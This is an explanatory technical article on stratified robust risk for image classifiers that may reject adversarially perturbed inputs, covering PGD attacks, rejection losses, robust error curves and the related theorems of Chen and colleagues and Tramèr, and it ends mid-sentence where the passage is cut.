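# Stratified robust risk: classifiers that must answer under small perturbations and may reject large ones

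## What changes when a robust classifier may refuse to answer?

Stratified robust risk is an error rate for classifiers that may decline to answer and whose inputs may have been deliberately altered. Two older error rates for such classifiers are flawed when refusals have a downside. One counts every refusal as an error, while the other lets a classifier score well even if it refuses nearly every input an attacker has altered, however slightly. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) proposed a measure between the two, which counts a refusal as an error if the altered input is close to the original but not if it is farther away.

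### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier will misclassify it. For example, a computer stores a photograph of a "speed limit 60" sign as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. An attacker can change those numbers slightly so that a person still sees a 60 but the classifier outputs "speed limit 80".

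"Small" needs a definition. Researchers fix a distance $d$ between images and a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest distance by which the attacker may move an input. The images within reach form a norm ball around the original $x$:

$$\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \epsilon\}$$

Most of the relevant experiments use the $\ell_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single number in the list. With $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may shift every colour value in the sign photograph at once, each by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The "ball" is then a cube with one dimension per colour value. For CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the cube has 3,072 dimensions.

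Nobody can search a cube like that exhaustively, so attackers follow the slope. Projected gradient descent (PGD) begins at the original photograph and computes, for each colour value, the direction that makes the label "60" less probable. It moves every value a small step $\eta$ in that direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

$$x_i = \text{Proj}_{\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)}\big(x_{i-1} + \eta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x_{i-1}}\, \ell(x_{i-1}, y))\big)$$

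Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true label $y$ shrinks, and Proj is the pulling-back step. Despite the name "gradient descent", this version increases the loss. Ten steps are enough against an undefended network. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It labelled 95.36% of the unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.22% after ten steps of PGD.

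Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the procedure runs PGD on the sign photograph against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the network's weights so that the altered photograph also gets the label "60". In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \ell(x', y;\theta)\Big]$$

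with PGD standing in for the inner maximum. The same ResNet-18, trained this way by Pang and colleagues, got 53.58% of the attacked images right, and its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 82.67%. That is a steep price, though published robust models tend to pay less. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended networks. For the 41 models whose exact architecture had a known undefended accuracy, the average loss on unaltered images was 7.92 percentage points.

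Any robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An attack such as PGD doesn't necessarily find the worst perturbation, so a better attack may succeed on an image where PGD fails.

### How far adversarial training has got

Interest in letting classifiers refuse grew out of frustration with adversarial training. Pang et al. and Chen et al. both begin by noting that the best adversarially trained models struggled to exceed 67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and both present rejection as a way around this limit.

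That 67% is out of date. It came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, and lowers a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack on it. In April 2026 the leading model on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The model, presented at a 2024 conference, is a very large network (WideResNet-94-16) trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

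The figure to use is 73.71%, although Bunzel calls a different model, MeanSparse, the most robust, at 75.28%. That higher figure is MeanSparse's score under AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse adds an operator to the leading network that makes AutoAttack less effective, and an attack designed to get around the operator lowers the model's score to 73.10%, which RobustBench uses to rank it.

This is real progress over the 0.0% that the same leaderboard gives for an undefended network and the 44.04% it gives for the 2018 model with which Madry and colleagues established adversarial training. But the leader's robust accuracy is still about 20 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. For about one image in five, the best available model classifies the original correctly but gets it wrong after some invisible change. The case for rejection rests largely on those images, because a classifier that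 cannot label them correctly under attack could perhaps refuse to answer instead of giving a wrong label.

The robustness of a classifier that may refuse to answer is hard to check. Tramèr (2022) points out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detectors of adversarial examples have lacked the benchmarks and long-standing baselines available for ordinary robust classifiers. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, does not provide them. It excludes defences that run an optimization loop at prediction time, since such loops often hamper the attack without making the model much more robust. The rule is sensible for a standardized test, but it excludes any classifier that searches the neighbourhood of an input before deciding whether to answer. Readers of the rejection literature therefore depend on each paper's own attacks and choice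 of error rate.

### Two ways to count a refusal

A selective classifier returns either a class or a rejection, written $\bot$. With $k$ classes, it is a function

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{1,\dots,k\} \cup \{\bot\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. The simplest way to build one is to take an ordinary classifier and reject whenever its confidence, the probability it gives to its top class, falls below a threshold.

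The older of the two error rates takes no notice of the new option. Standard robust error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget produces anything other than the right class:

$$R_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y\}\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. Since $\bot$ never equals $y$, a rejection anywhere in the ball makes the input count as an error.

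Robust error with detection splits the condition in two:

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) \ne y\} \;\vee\; \max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

The sign $\vee$ means "or". The first part covers only the clean input, where the classifier must give the right class. The second part covers the perturbed inputs, where the right class and a rejection are equally good. Tramèr explains that the first part is necessary because a defence that rejected every input would otherwise be perfectly robust.

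Both formulas work input by input, so one photograph is enough to compare them. Suppose its true label is "speed limit 60" and five classifiers differ in how they treat the photographs within the budget.

| What the classifier does with the sign | Standard robust error | Robust error with detection |
|---|---|---|
| Answers "60" on every photograph in the ball | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "60" up to half the budget, rejects everything beyond | 1 | 0 |
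| Answers "60" on the original only, rejects every altered photograph | 1 | 0 |
| Rejects the original, answers "60" on every altered photograph | 1 | 1 |
| Answers "80" on one altered photograph and "60" on all the rest | 1 | 1 |

Robust error with detection never exceeds standard robust error, because anything that counts as an error under the first also counts as one under the second. The two are equal for a classifier that never rejects.

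The classifiers in the second and third rows behave very differently but get the same score on each measure. One reads the sign through a good deal of tampering and refuses to answer when the tampering becomes heavy. The other refuses if a single pixel changes by a single step. Most people would much rather have the first in their car. Standard robust error counts both as errors and robust error with detection counts neither, so reporting both numbers does not distinguish the two classifiers.

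### When refusing costs something

Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that passes a perturbed "speed limit 60" sign. If its classifier rejects the image, the car has no speed limit to act on. The car may be unable to respond properly, and a person may have to step in and adjust the speed. This is a milder failure than misreading the sign, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining is often much safer. It is still a failure, because it interrupts the service and requires human attention.

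Standard robust error sets the cost of rejecting a perturbed image too high, because it counts a rejection as equal to a misclassification. A developer who minimized it would have no reason to add a reject option. Robust error with detection sets the cost at zero for any perturbed image. This mistake seems worse than it first appears, because it also changes what an attacker can do unnoticed.

A measure that doesn't penalize these rejections misses attacks that use a tiny change to make the classifier refuse to answer. An attacker who wants the car to hesitate at every sign can succeed by making the classifier reject the signs, even if it never misreads one.

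For some systems, it is fair to assume that rejection carries no penalty. A phone that fails to recognize its owner can take another photograph, and little is lost. The objection is to using the same measure for systems that cannot get another input.

How much the measure can hide is clear from one result on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues tested confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), an earlier method that trains a network to be unsure about perturbed images and then rejects whatever it is unsure about. The budget was 0.4 on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, which is large, and larger than the 0.3 used in training. By the usual measures CCAT did well:

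- It rejected only 1.82% of clean test images.
- Its robust accuracy with detection, which is 1 minus the robust error with detection, was 75.50%. Four other existing methods in the same comparison scored zero at this budget.

The researchers then looked for rejections close to the original images. For 99.30% of the test digits, they found a perturbation of at most 0.02 that CCAT rejected. That is a twentieth of the budget, or about five grey levels out of 255.

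The two results are consistent because most of CCAT's 75.50% came from rejecting images, and the rejections began after very small changes. When Chen and colleagues counted rejections within 0.02 as errors and changed nothing else, CCAT's failure rate on the digits rose from 24.5% to 99.4%. So about 75 of every 100 digits had counted as robust even though an attacker could get them rejected with a barely visible change.

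The 0.02 perturbations came from a deliberate search, and random noise of the same size might do nothing, so the result doesn't show that CCAT rejects nearly every slightly noisy digit. As evidence about attackers, though, the 99.30% is firmer than the 75.50% robust accuracy. A better attack could lower the robust accuracy, but it could only add to the 99.30%, which counts rejections that the researchers found.

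## How does stratified robust risk price a rejection?

Stratified robust risk adds a second, smaller distance to the attacker's budget. This inner radius is a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget $\epsilon$, where $\alpha$ can be anything from 0 to 1. Within the inner radius $\alpha\epsilon$ the classifier must give the right class. Between the inner radius and the edge of the budget it may give the right class or reject. Chen and colleagues, who call the measure the robust error with rejection at $\alpha$, define it as

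$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \ne y\} \;\vee\; \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

An input counts as an error if some perturbation within $\alpha\epsilon$ produces anything other than the right class, or if some perturbation within $\epsilon$ produces a wrong class. For the "speed limit 60" sign with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 1/4$, the classifier has to answer "60" as long as the attacker shifts no colour value by more than 2 steps. It may refuse if the attacker goes further, up to 8 steps, but answering "80" is an error for any change up to that limit.

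### Separating refusals from wrong answers

The formula checks some mistakes twice, because a wrong class inside the inner radius also lies inside the full budget. Chen and colleagues prove that the risk stays the same if the search within the inner radius looks only for refusals:

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\} \;\vee\; \max_{x'' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

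The proof is short because any output other than $y$ is either a rejection or a wrong class, and the search over the full budget already finds every wrong class.

This version is the more useful of the two in practice because a tester can see from it what to look for. One search, which Chen and colleagues call the inner attack, looks for a perturbation within $\alpha\epsilon$ that gets the input rejected. Another, the outer attack, looks for a perturbation within $\epsilon$ that gets the input accepted and misclassified. The input fails if either search succeeds.

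At $\alpha = 1$ both searches cover the whole budget, so a rejection or a wrong class anywhere is an error, and the risk equals the standard robust error. At $\alpha = 0$ the inner search covers only the unaltered input, so a rejection is an error only there, and the risk equals the robust error with detection. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) had already stated this requirement in words in *Playing it Safe*. If a classifier never rejects, the inner search finds no rejections, so the risk equals the standard robust error at every $\alpha$.

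The risk never falls as $\alpha$ rises. A larger $\alpha$ gives the attacker more room to find a rejection and does not change the search for wrong classes, so an input that fails at one value of $\alpha$ also fails at every larger value. The robust error curve plots this risk against $\alpha$. It starts at the robust error with detection and ends at the standard robust error.

The curve separates some of the sign readers that tied on both older measures in the earlier table. The one that answers "60" up to half the budget and rejects everything beyond that has a risk of 0 for every $\alpha$ up to 1/2 and 1 after that, while the one that rejects every altered photograph has a risk of 0 only at $\alpha = 0$. CCAT's failure rates on MNIST, 24.5% and 99.4%, are two points on one curve, at $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.05$.

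This metric is older than the 2023 paper. The same six researchers presented an earlier form of it, along with a training method, in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers With a Reject Option*, at a 2022 workshop on adversarial machine learning at the artificial-intelligence conference AAAI. According to Jiefeng Chen's *Conference Publications* page, it won a best paper award there. The 2023 paper doesn't cite it. The contribution Chen and colleagues list in 2023 is the rejection loss, which turns the metric from a stand-alone error rate into one case of a more general loss.

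### A price that depends on distance

With a single inner radius, rejecting an input perturbed to just inside the radius counts as much as misclassifying it, while rejecting one just outside carries no penalty. It's hard to think of an application where the penalty changes that abruptly, and even if there were one, somebody would have to know what radius to use.

Chen and colleagues therefore let the penalty for rejecting an input change gradually with the distance $r$ that the attacker has moved it. This penalty, the rejection loss $\ell^{\text{rej}}(r)$, lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 makes rejection as bad as misclassification. They focus on losses that never increase with $r$, because a classifier should handle small perturbations correctly, whereas large ones are often harder and rejection may be the best available response.

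They work with two families of prices. The step rejection loss is the hard line again, now with its position written as $\alpha_0$:

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = \mathbf{1}\{r \le \alpha_0\epsilon\}$$

The ramp rejection loss falls smoothly from 1 at the original input to 0 at the edge of the budget:

$$\ell^{\text{rej}}(r) = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\Big)^t$$

The exponent $t$ sets how quickly the penalty for a rejection falls with distance. Halfway to the edge, the penalty is 1/2 on the linear ramp ($t=1$), 1/4 on the squared ramp ($t=2$) and 1/16 when $t=4$, so larger exponents penalize rejections at moderate distances less.

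The total robust loss is the expected worst loss that an attacker can cause under a given price:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell^{\text{rej}}) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in \mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \big(\mathbf{1}\{f(x') \notin \{y,\bot\}\} \;\vee\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = \bot\}\,\ell^{\text{rej}}(d(x,x'))\big)\Big]$$

For each input, the attacker picks the most damaging perturbation within reach. If any perturbation leads to a wrong class, the loss is 1. If none does but some are rejected, the attacker picks the rejected one nearest to the original input, because the loss for a rejection never increases with distance. If the classifier answers correctly on every perturbation within reach, the loss is 0.

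Suppose the classifier never misreads the "speed limit 60" sign within the budget, but an attacker can get the sign rejected, and the smallest perturbation that does so is 0.3 of the budget. The sign then contributes 0.7 to the risk under the linear ramp and 0.49 under the squared ramp. Under a step at $\alpha_0 = 1/4$ it contributes nothing, because the rejection lies outside the inner radius, and under a step at $\alpha_0 = 1/2$ it contributes 1.

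### Recovering the loss from the curve

Let $s(\alpha) = R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f,\alpha)$ be the height of the robust error curve. For any price that starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the edge of the budget, this curve determines the total robust loss, so there is no need to compute the loss separately for each price.

To see why, let $a$ be the smallest $\alpha$ at which a given input counts as an error. If the attacker can get the input misclassified, or the classifier rejects it when clean, then $a = 0$. If the attacker can't get it misclassified and the nearest rejected point is at distance $r$, then $a = r/\epsilon$. Inputs that the classifier gets right everywhere never count as errors and add nothing to the loss. The height of the curve at $\alpha$ is then the share of inputs with $a \le \alpha$.

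Write $c(\alpha)$ for the price of a refusal at distance $\alpha\epsilon$. An input with the value $a$ then costs $c(a)$. Since the price ends at 0, this cost equals the sum of all the falls in price between $a$ and 1:

$$c(a) = -\int_a^1 dc(\alpha)$$

A fall in price at a particular $\alpha$ appears in this sum for every input with $a \le \alpha$, and the share of such inputs is $s(\alpha)$. Averaging over all inputs gives the formula that Chen and colleagues prove:

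$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell^{\text{rej}}) = -\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\,dc(\alpha)$$

The minus sign makes the result positive, because the loss for a rejection falls as the perturbation grows. The total robust loss is a weighted average of the curve's height, with the most weight where the loss for a rejection falls fastest.

For a step, the whole drop happens at $\alpha_0$, so all the weight falls on that one point and the loss is $s(\alpha_0)$. In other words, the stratified robust risk at $\alpha$ is the total robust loss for a step at $\alpha$. A ramp spreads the weight over the whole budget:

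$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell^{\text{rej}}) = \int_0^1 w(\alpha)\,s(\alpha)\,d\alpha, \qquad w(\alpha) = t(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$$

For the linear ramp, the weight $w$ is 1 everywhere, so the loss is the area under the curve. This area is also the expected stratified robust risk for a developer who believes there is a sharp cutoff between perturbations the classifier must answer and those it may reject, and who considers every cutoff between 0 and $\epsilon$ equally likely.

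Chen and colleagues state the formula under four conditions: the price never rises with distance, is differentiable almost everywhere, equals 1 at distance 0, and equals 0 at distance $\epsilon$. A step is flat on both sides of its jump, so its ordinary derivative is zero almost everywhere, and the integral has to count the jump itself. Chen and colleagues also say that step losses in general meet the conditions, but a step at $\alpha_0 = 1$ does not, because its price is still 1 at distance $\epsilon$.

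For prices that don't start at 1 or don't end at 0, they prove a more general version:

$$L_\epsilon(f;\ell^{\text{rej}}) = s(0) + \big(\ell^{\text{rej}}(0) - 1\big)\,p_{\text{rej}} + \int_0^1 \ell^{\text{rej}}(\alpha\epsilon)\,ds(\alpha)$$

Here $p_{\text{rej}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier rejects when clean and does not misclassify under any perturbation within the budget. The term $s(0)$ assigns a price of 1 to every input that fails at $\alpha = 0$. This is too high for a clean rejection if the price at distance 0 is below 1, and the term with $p_{\text{rej}}$ corrects the difference. The integral covers the inputs that fail only at some larger $\alpha$ and assigns each one the price at the distance of its nearest rejected perturbation. This version still requires that the price never rise with distance and that the curve be right-semicontinuous, which restricts how it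 may jump.

With a step at 1, the price is 1 over the whole budget. The middle term vanishes, the integral is $s(1) - s(0)$, and the loss is $s(1)$, which is the standard robust error, as it should be. When the price starts at 1 and ends at 0, integration by parts reduces the general formula to the shorter one.

### Two classifiers under different prices

A hypothetical classifier A has a robust error curve that stays at 0.375 up to $\alpha = 1/2$, then rises linearly to 0.625 at $\alpha = 1$. A curve can have this shape when the classifier rejects inputs close to a decision boundary. A second hypothetical classifier, B, never rejects, so its curve is flat at 0.5.

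| Rejection loss | Total robust loss of A | Total robust loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| Step at any $\alpha_0$ up to 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Squared ramp | about 0.396 | 0.5 |
| Linear ramp | 0.4375 | 0.5 |
| Step at 3/4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Step at 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

The step values are heights on the curve. The ramp values are easiest to follow if we divide A's inputs into three groups. For 37.5% of them, the attacker can cause a misclassification or the classifier rejects the clean input, so the loss is 1 under every rejection loss in the table. Another 37.5% never fail. For the remaining 25%, the distance to the nearest rejection is spread evenly between half the budget and the full budget.

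The linear ramp falls from 1/2 to 0 over that outer half, averaging 1/4, so the 25% add $0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.0625$ and the total is 0.4375. The squared ramp averages 1/12 over the same stretch, so the 25% add about 0.021 and the total is about 0.396. The integral formula gives the same answers. For the linear ramp, the area under A's curve is a rectangle of 0.375 plus a triangle of 0.0625.

A is the better classifier for every step below 3/4 of the budget and for both ramps, and B is better for steps above 3/4. Standard robust error alone would favour B (0.5, against 0.625 for A), while robust error with detection alone would favour A (0.375, against 0.5 for B). A developer could not learn from either error that the ranking changes at 3/4 of the budget, and the choice between the classifiers depends on that change.

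In the classical theory of classification with a reject option, which goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow, the penalty for rejecting is usually the same for every input. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) extends this theory to perturbed inputs in two-class problems. A constant penalty of 1/2 does not start at 1 or end at 0, so the general version applies. A's loss is then $0.375 - 0.5\,p_{\text{rej}} + 0.5 \times 0.25$, or $0.5 - 0.5\,p_{\text{rej}}$.

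So A ties with B if $p_{\text{rej}}$ is zero and beats it otherwise. Clean rejections help A because the curve is held fixed, which means that if more of the 37.5% that fail at $\alpha = 0$ are rejections, fewer are wrong answers. The curve doesn't distinguish between the two, so anyone who thinks a clean rejection is less serious than a misclassification needs $p_{\text{rej}}$ as well.

### Why report the whole curve

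The people who train and test a classifier often don't know how bad a rejection will be where the classifier is eventually used. The same sign reader might go into a car with a driver ready to take over and into one without. Chen and colleagues assume that the rejection loss is unknown during training and that the learning method should work for a range of reasonable losses. They recommend publishing the curve so that each user can apply their own rejection loss afterwards, and they think the curve is worth having even for a classifier trained with one particular loss in mind.

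Some classifiers can also be compared by their curves alone, without choosing a price. If one classifier's curve lies below another's at every $\alpha$, its total robust loss is lower or equal for every price that never rises, starts at 1 and reaches 0 at the edge of the budget, because the loss is a weighted average of the curve's heights. If the curves cross, as A's and B's do, the ranking depends on the price, since some step favours one classifier and another step favours the other.

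CCAT on MNIST shows how much the choice of rejection loss can change a real result. Its two failure rates are its total robust losses when the rejection loss is a step at 0 and a step at 0.05. Chen and colleagues measured a total robust loss of 0.955 with the squared ramp and 0.914 with the $t = 4$ ramp, even though the latter assigns a loss of only 1/16 to a rejection at half the perturbation budget. The total stays high because most of CCAT's rejections begin so close to the original image that the rejection loss has hardly dropped.

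In practice, researchers measure the curve at several points and interpolate between them. Chen and colleagues ran their attacks at ten values of $\alpha$, eight between 0 and 0.3 and the other two at 0.5 and 1. They chose mostly small values because they care mainly about rejections of small perturbations. They then joined the points with straight lines and computed the ramp losses numerically from the resulting curve.

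This leaves two measurements to cover the outer half of the budget. How much that matters depends on the ramp, since one with exponent $t$ puts a share $(1/2)^t$ of its weight beyond $\alpha = 1/2$. That share is 50% for the linear ramp, 25% for the squared ramp and about 6% for $t = 4$. If a tester had measured A's curve only at 1/2 and 1, A's true loss under the linear ramp could lie anywhere between 0.375 and 0.5, depending on where the curve rose between those points. Under the squared ramp, the range would be 0.375 to 0.4375. Chen and colleagues use $t = 2$ and $t = 4$ in their main comparison, so the gap has a limited effect there. A tester using the linear ramp would want more measurements.

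As with any error rate measured by attack, the true curve can also lie above the measured one.

### What the price leaves out

The penalty for a rejection depends only on the size of the perturbation. The argument for lowering it as perturbations grow is that larger ones are harder to handle. It is less clear that rejecting them does less harm. A car that gets no speed limit from a sign is in the same position whether the attacker changed the colour values by 2 steps or by 8. The falling penalty is therefore better understood as a standard for what we can fairly expect of a classifier than as an estimate of harm.

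The classifier also can't determine the penalty for a rejection when it decides. It receives only the altered image, so it can't measure how far the attacker moved the image from the original. A developer therefore can't implement the rule "reject only beyond $\alpha\epsilon$" directly and has to find some visible property of the image that correlates with that distance.

The harm from a rejection also depends on what the image shows. Refusing to classify a stop sign could lead to a crash, while refusing to classify a billboard probably changes nothing. Every penalty above is the same for both refusals if the attacker perturbed both images equally. Two classifiers could therefore have identical curves even though one refuses mostly stop signs and the other mostly billboards.

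Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave to future work a rejection loss of the form $\ell^{\text{rej}}(r,x)$, which varies with the input as well as the distance. Part of the problem seems manageable without new theory. Because the total robust loss is an average over inputs, a developer could measure one curve for stop signs and another for billboards, apply a different rejection loss to each, and average the results, weighted by how common each kind of image is. This works when the inputs fall into a few known groups with enough test images in each. It doesn't help if the appropriate loss depends on circumstances outside the image, such as whether the car is already braking. Misclassifications would also need separate weights if some are worse than others, since the total robust loss counts every wrong answer as 1, whether the car misreads a stop sign or an advertisement.

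The harm per refusal also grows with the rate of refusals, which an average over separate inputs can't capture. Suppose a remote operator can handle ten refused signs an hour. Five refusals an hour cause little trouble, but fifty leave forty without a response. The total robust loss adds up refusals as if each did the same harm regardless of the others.

The curve gives the share of inputs that an attacker could get refused or misclassified by choosing the worst perturbation for each one. It doesn't measure the operator's workload in ordinary use, where most inputs have no attacker behind them and the workload depends on how often the classifier refuses unaltered images. Chen and colleagues control that rate separately, before comparing the methods. They set each method's rejection rule to refuse about 1% of the clean validation images that the classifier labels correctly on MNIST, and about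 5% on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. This limits unnecessary refusals of clean images, but it doesn't limit how many refusals an attacker can cause at once.

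## When does permission to reject make the problem easier?

Permission to reject beyond the inner radius helps exactly as much as cutting the attacker's budget from $\epsilon$ to $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. The lowest stratified robust risk any selective classifier can reach at budget $\epsilon$ equals the lowest standard robust error any ordinary classifier can reach at the smaller budget. For the sign reader with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and $\alpha = 1/4$, the smaller budget is 5 steps per colour value instead of 8. The benefit depends on the data, because the cut only matters for images that 8 steps can push across a decision boundary and 5 steps can't.

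### How far apart two images must lie

A classifier receives only the altered image, which may be a small perturbation of one sign and a large perturbation of another. Suppose an altered image lies 2 steps from a "60" sign and 8 steps from an "80" sign. If it came from the "60" sign, the classifier must answer "60", because 2 steps is within the inner radius. If it came from the "80" sign, the classifier must answer "80" or reject. No output meets both requirements, so every classifier fails on at least one of the two signs.

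Such a photograph exists whenever the two originals are at most 10 steps apart. In general, take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ of different classes. If they are at most $(1+\alpha)\epsilon$ apart, the straight line between them contains a point within $\alpha\epsilon$ of one and within $\epsilon$ of the other. If they are farther apart, the triangle inequality rules out any such point. A classifier can therefore handle both inputs only if

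$$d(x_1,x_2) > (1+\alpha)\epsilon$$

For standard robustness ($\alpha = 1$), the gap must exceed $2\epsilon$ so that the two balls don't touch. For detection ($\alpha = 0$), the gap must exceed $\epsilon$ so that neither ball contains the other's centre. The balls may then overlap, and the classifier can reject in the overlap.

The condition is also sufficient. If every two inputs of different classes are more than $(1+\alpha)\epsilon$ apart, a classifier can give the right class within $\alpha\epsilon$ of each input and reject everywhere else. A wrong class within the budget would require a point within $\epsilon$ of one input and within $\alpha\epsilon$ of an input from another class, and no such point exists. But building this classifier requires knowing every possible input in advance, so it doesn't help with unseen photographs.

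### Rejecting everything near the boundary

Chen and colleagues give a construction that needs no such list. They start from any base classifier $f^*$ and reject every input within $\delta\epsilon$ of its decision boundary, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1:

$$f_\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \bot & \text{if } f^*(z) \ne f^*(x) \text{ for some } z \in \mathcal{N}(x,\delta\epsilon) \\ f^*(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

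Their Theorem 1 bounds the whole robust error curve of $f_\delta$ by the standard robust error of the base classifier at another radius:

$$R^{\text{rej}}_\epsilon(f_\delta,\alpha) \le R_{\epsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \epsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon,\ (1-\delta)\epsilon\}$$

To prove it, take an input $x$ with true class $y$ on which $f_\delta$ fails. An attacker can either get it rejected within the inner radius or get it accepted with a wrong class within the budget.

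- **Rejection.** Suppose $f_\delta$ rejects some $x'$ within $\alpha\epsilon$ of $x$. Then the base classifier gives a different class to some point $z$ within $\delta\epsilon$ of $x'$. At most one of the two classes can be $y$, so the base classifier is wrong at $x'$ or at $z$. Both points lie within $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ of $x$.
- **Wrong class.** Suppose $f_\delta$ accepts some $x''$ within $\epsilon$ of $x$ and gives it a wrong class. Since $f_\delta$ accepted it, the base classifier gives the same wrong class everywhere within $\delta\epsilon$ of $x''$. Now move from $x''$ straight towards $x$, covering a fraction $\delta$ of the distance. The new point, $\delta x + (1-\delta)x''$, is still within $\delta\epsilon$ of $x''$, so the base classifier is wrong there too. But it is within $(1-\delta)\epsilon$ of $x$.

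In both cases the base classifier makes an error within $\epsilon'$ of $x$, so $x$ also counts towards $R_{\epsilon'}(f^*)$. Averaging over inputs gives the theorem.

A larger $\delta$ raises $(\alpha+\delta)\epsilon$ and lowers $(1-\delta)\epsilon$. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which happens at

$$\delta = \frac{1-\alpha}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{(1+\alpha)\epsilon}{2}$$

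With a budget of 8 steps and an inner radius of 2, the best rule rejects any photograph for which the base classifier changes its answer within 3 steps. If this rule rejects a photograph within 2 steps of the original, the base classifier makes an error within $2+3=5$ steps of the original. If the rule accepts a wrong answer within 8 steps, the base classifier also makes an error within $8-3=5$ steps.

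Chen and colleagues state the theorem for two classes, but the proof works for any number, because the only fact it uses about classes is that two different ones can't both be right. This matters because they test their method on data with ten classes. The proof does require a distance that comes from a norm, since it measures distance along a straight line.

The rule $f_\delta$ doesn't depend on $\alpha$, so a single choice of $\delta$ gives a bound at every $\alpha$. Suppose $f^*$ classifies every clean input correctly with a margin above $3\epsilon/4$. With $\delta = 1/4$, the stratified robust risk is zero for every $\alpha$ up to 1/2. The base classifier alone could do much worse, since it fails on every input with a margin between $3\epsilon/4$ and $\epsilon$.

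The theorem's guarantee is weaker at larger $\alpha$. Once $\alpha$ exceeds $1-\delta$, the radius $\epsilon'$ is larger than $\epsilon$, and $f_\delta$ may do worse than the classifier it was built from. A developer who doesn't know the inner radius in advance has to choose which part of the curve to improve.

### From detection back to classification

Tramèr had already proved the case $\alpha = 0$, where the best radius is $\epsilon/2$. His Theorem 5 turns a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ into a detector for attacks at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input whose classification changes within $\epsilon/2$. This construction is $f_\delta$ with $\delta = 1/2$. Chen and colleagues note that their theorem includes Tramèr's result as a special case.

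Conversely, his Theorem 4 shows how to turn a detector into an ordinary classifier whose standard robust error at $\epsilon/2$ is no higher than the detector's robust error with detection at $\epsilon$. When the detector accepts an input, the classifier copies its answer. When the detector rejects, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for a point the detector accepts and returns the detector's answer for that point. If there is no such point, it picks a class at random.

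The idea comes from error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, its valid messages must be far enough apart that a receiver can correct half as many errors by choosing the nearest valid one. In Tramèr's version, the clean images are the valid messages and the perturbations are the errors.

Tramèr's argument also works with an inner radius, though this extension is derived here and is not a theorem in his paper. Let $g$ be any selective classifier. Define an ordinary classifier $h$ that, given an input $z$, searches within $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/2$ of $z$ for a point that $g$ accepts, possibly $z$ itself, and returns the class $g$ gives that point. If $g$ accepts no point in that range, $h$ returns an arbitrary class.

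Now take an input $x$ on which $g$ does not fail, and let an attacker move it to some $z$ within $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. The search always has something to find, because moving from $z$ towards $x$ by $(1-\alpha)\epsilon/2$ (or stopping at $x$, if that is nearer) leads to a point within

$$\frac{(1+\alpha)\epsilon}{2} - \frac{(1-\alpha)\epsilon}{2} = \alpha\epsilon$$

of $x$, where $g$ never rejects. And whatever accepted point the search finds has the right class, because it lies within

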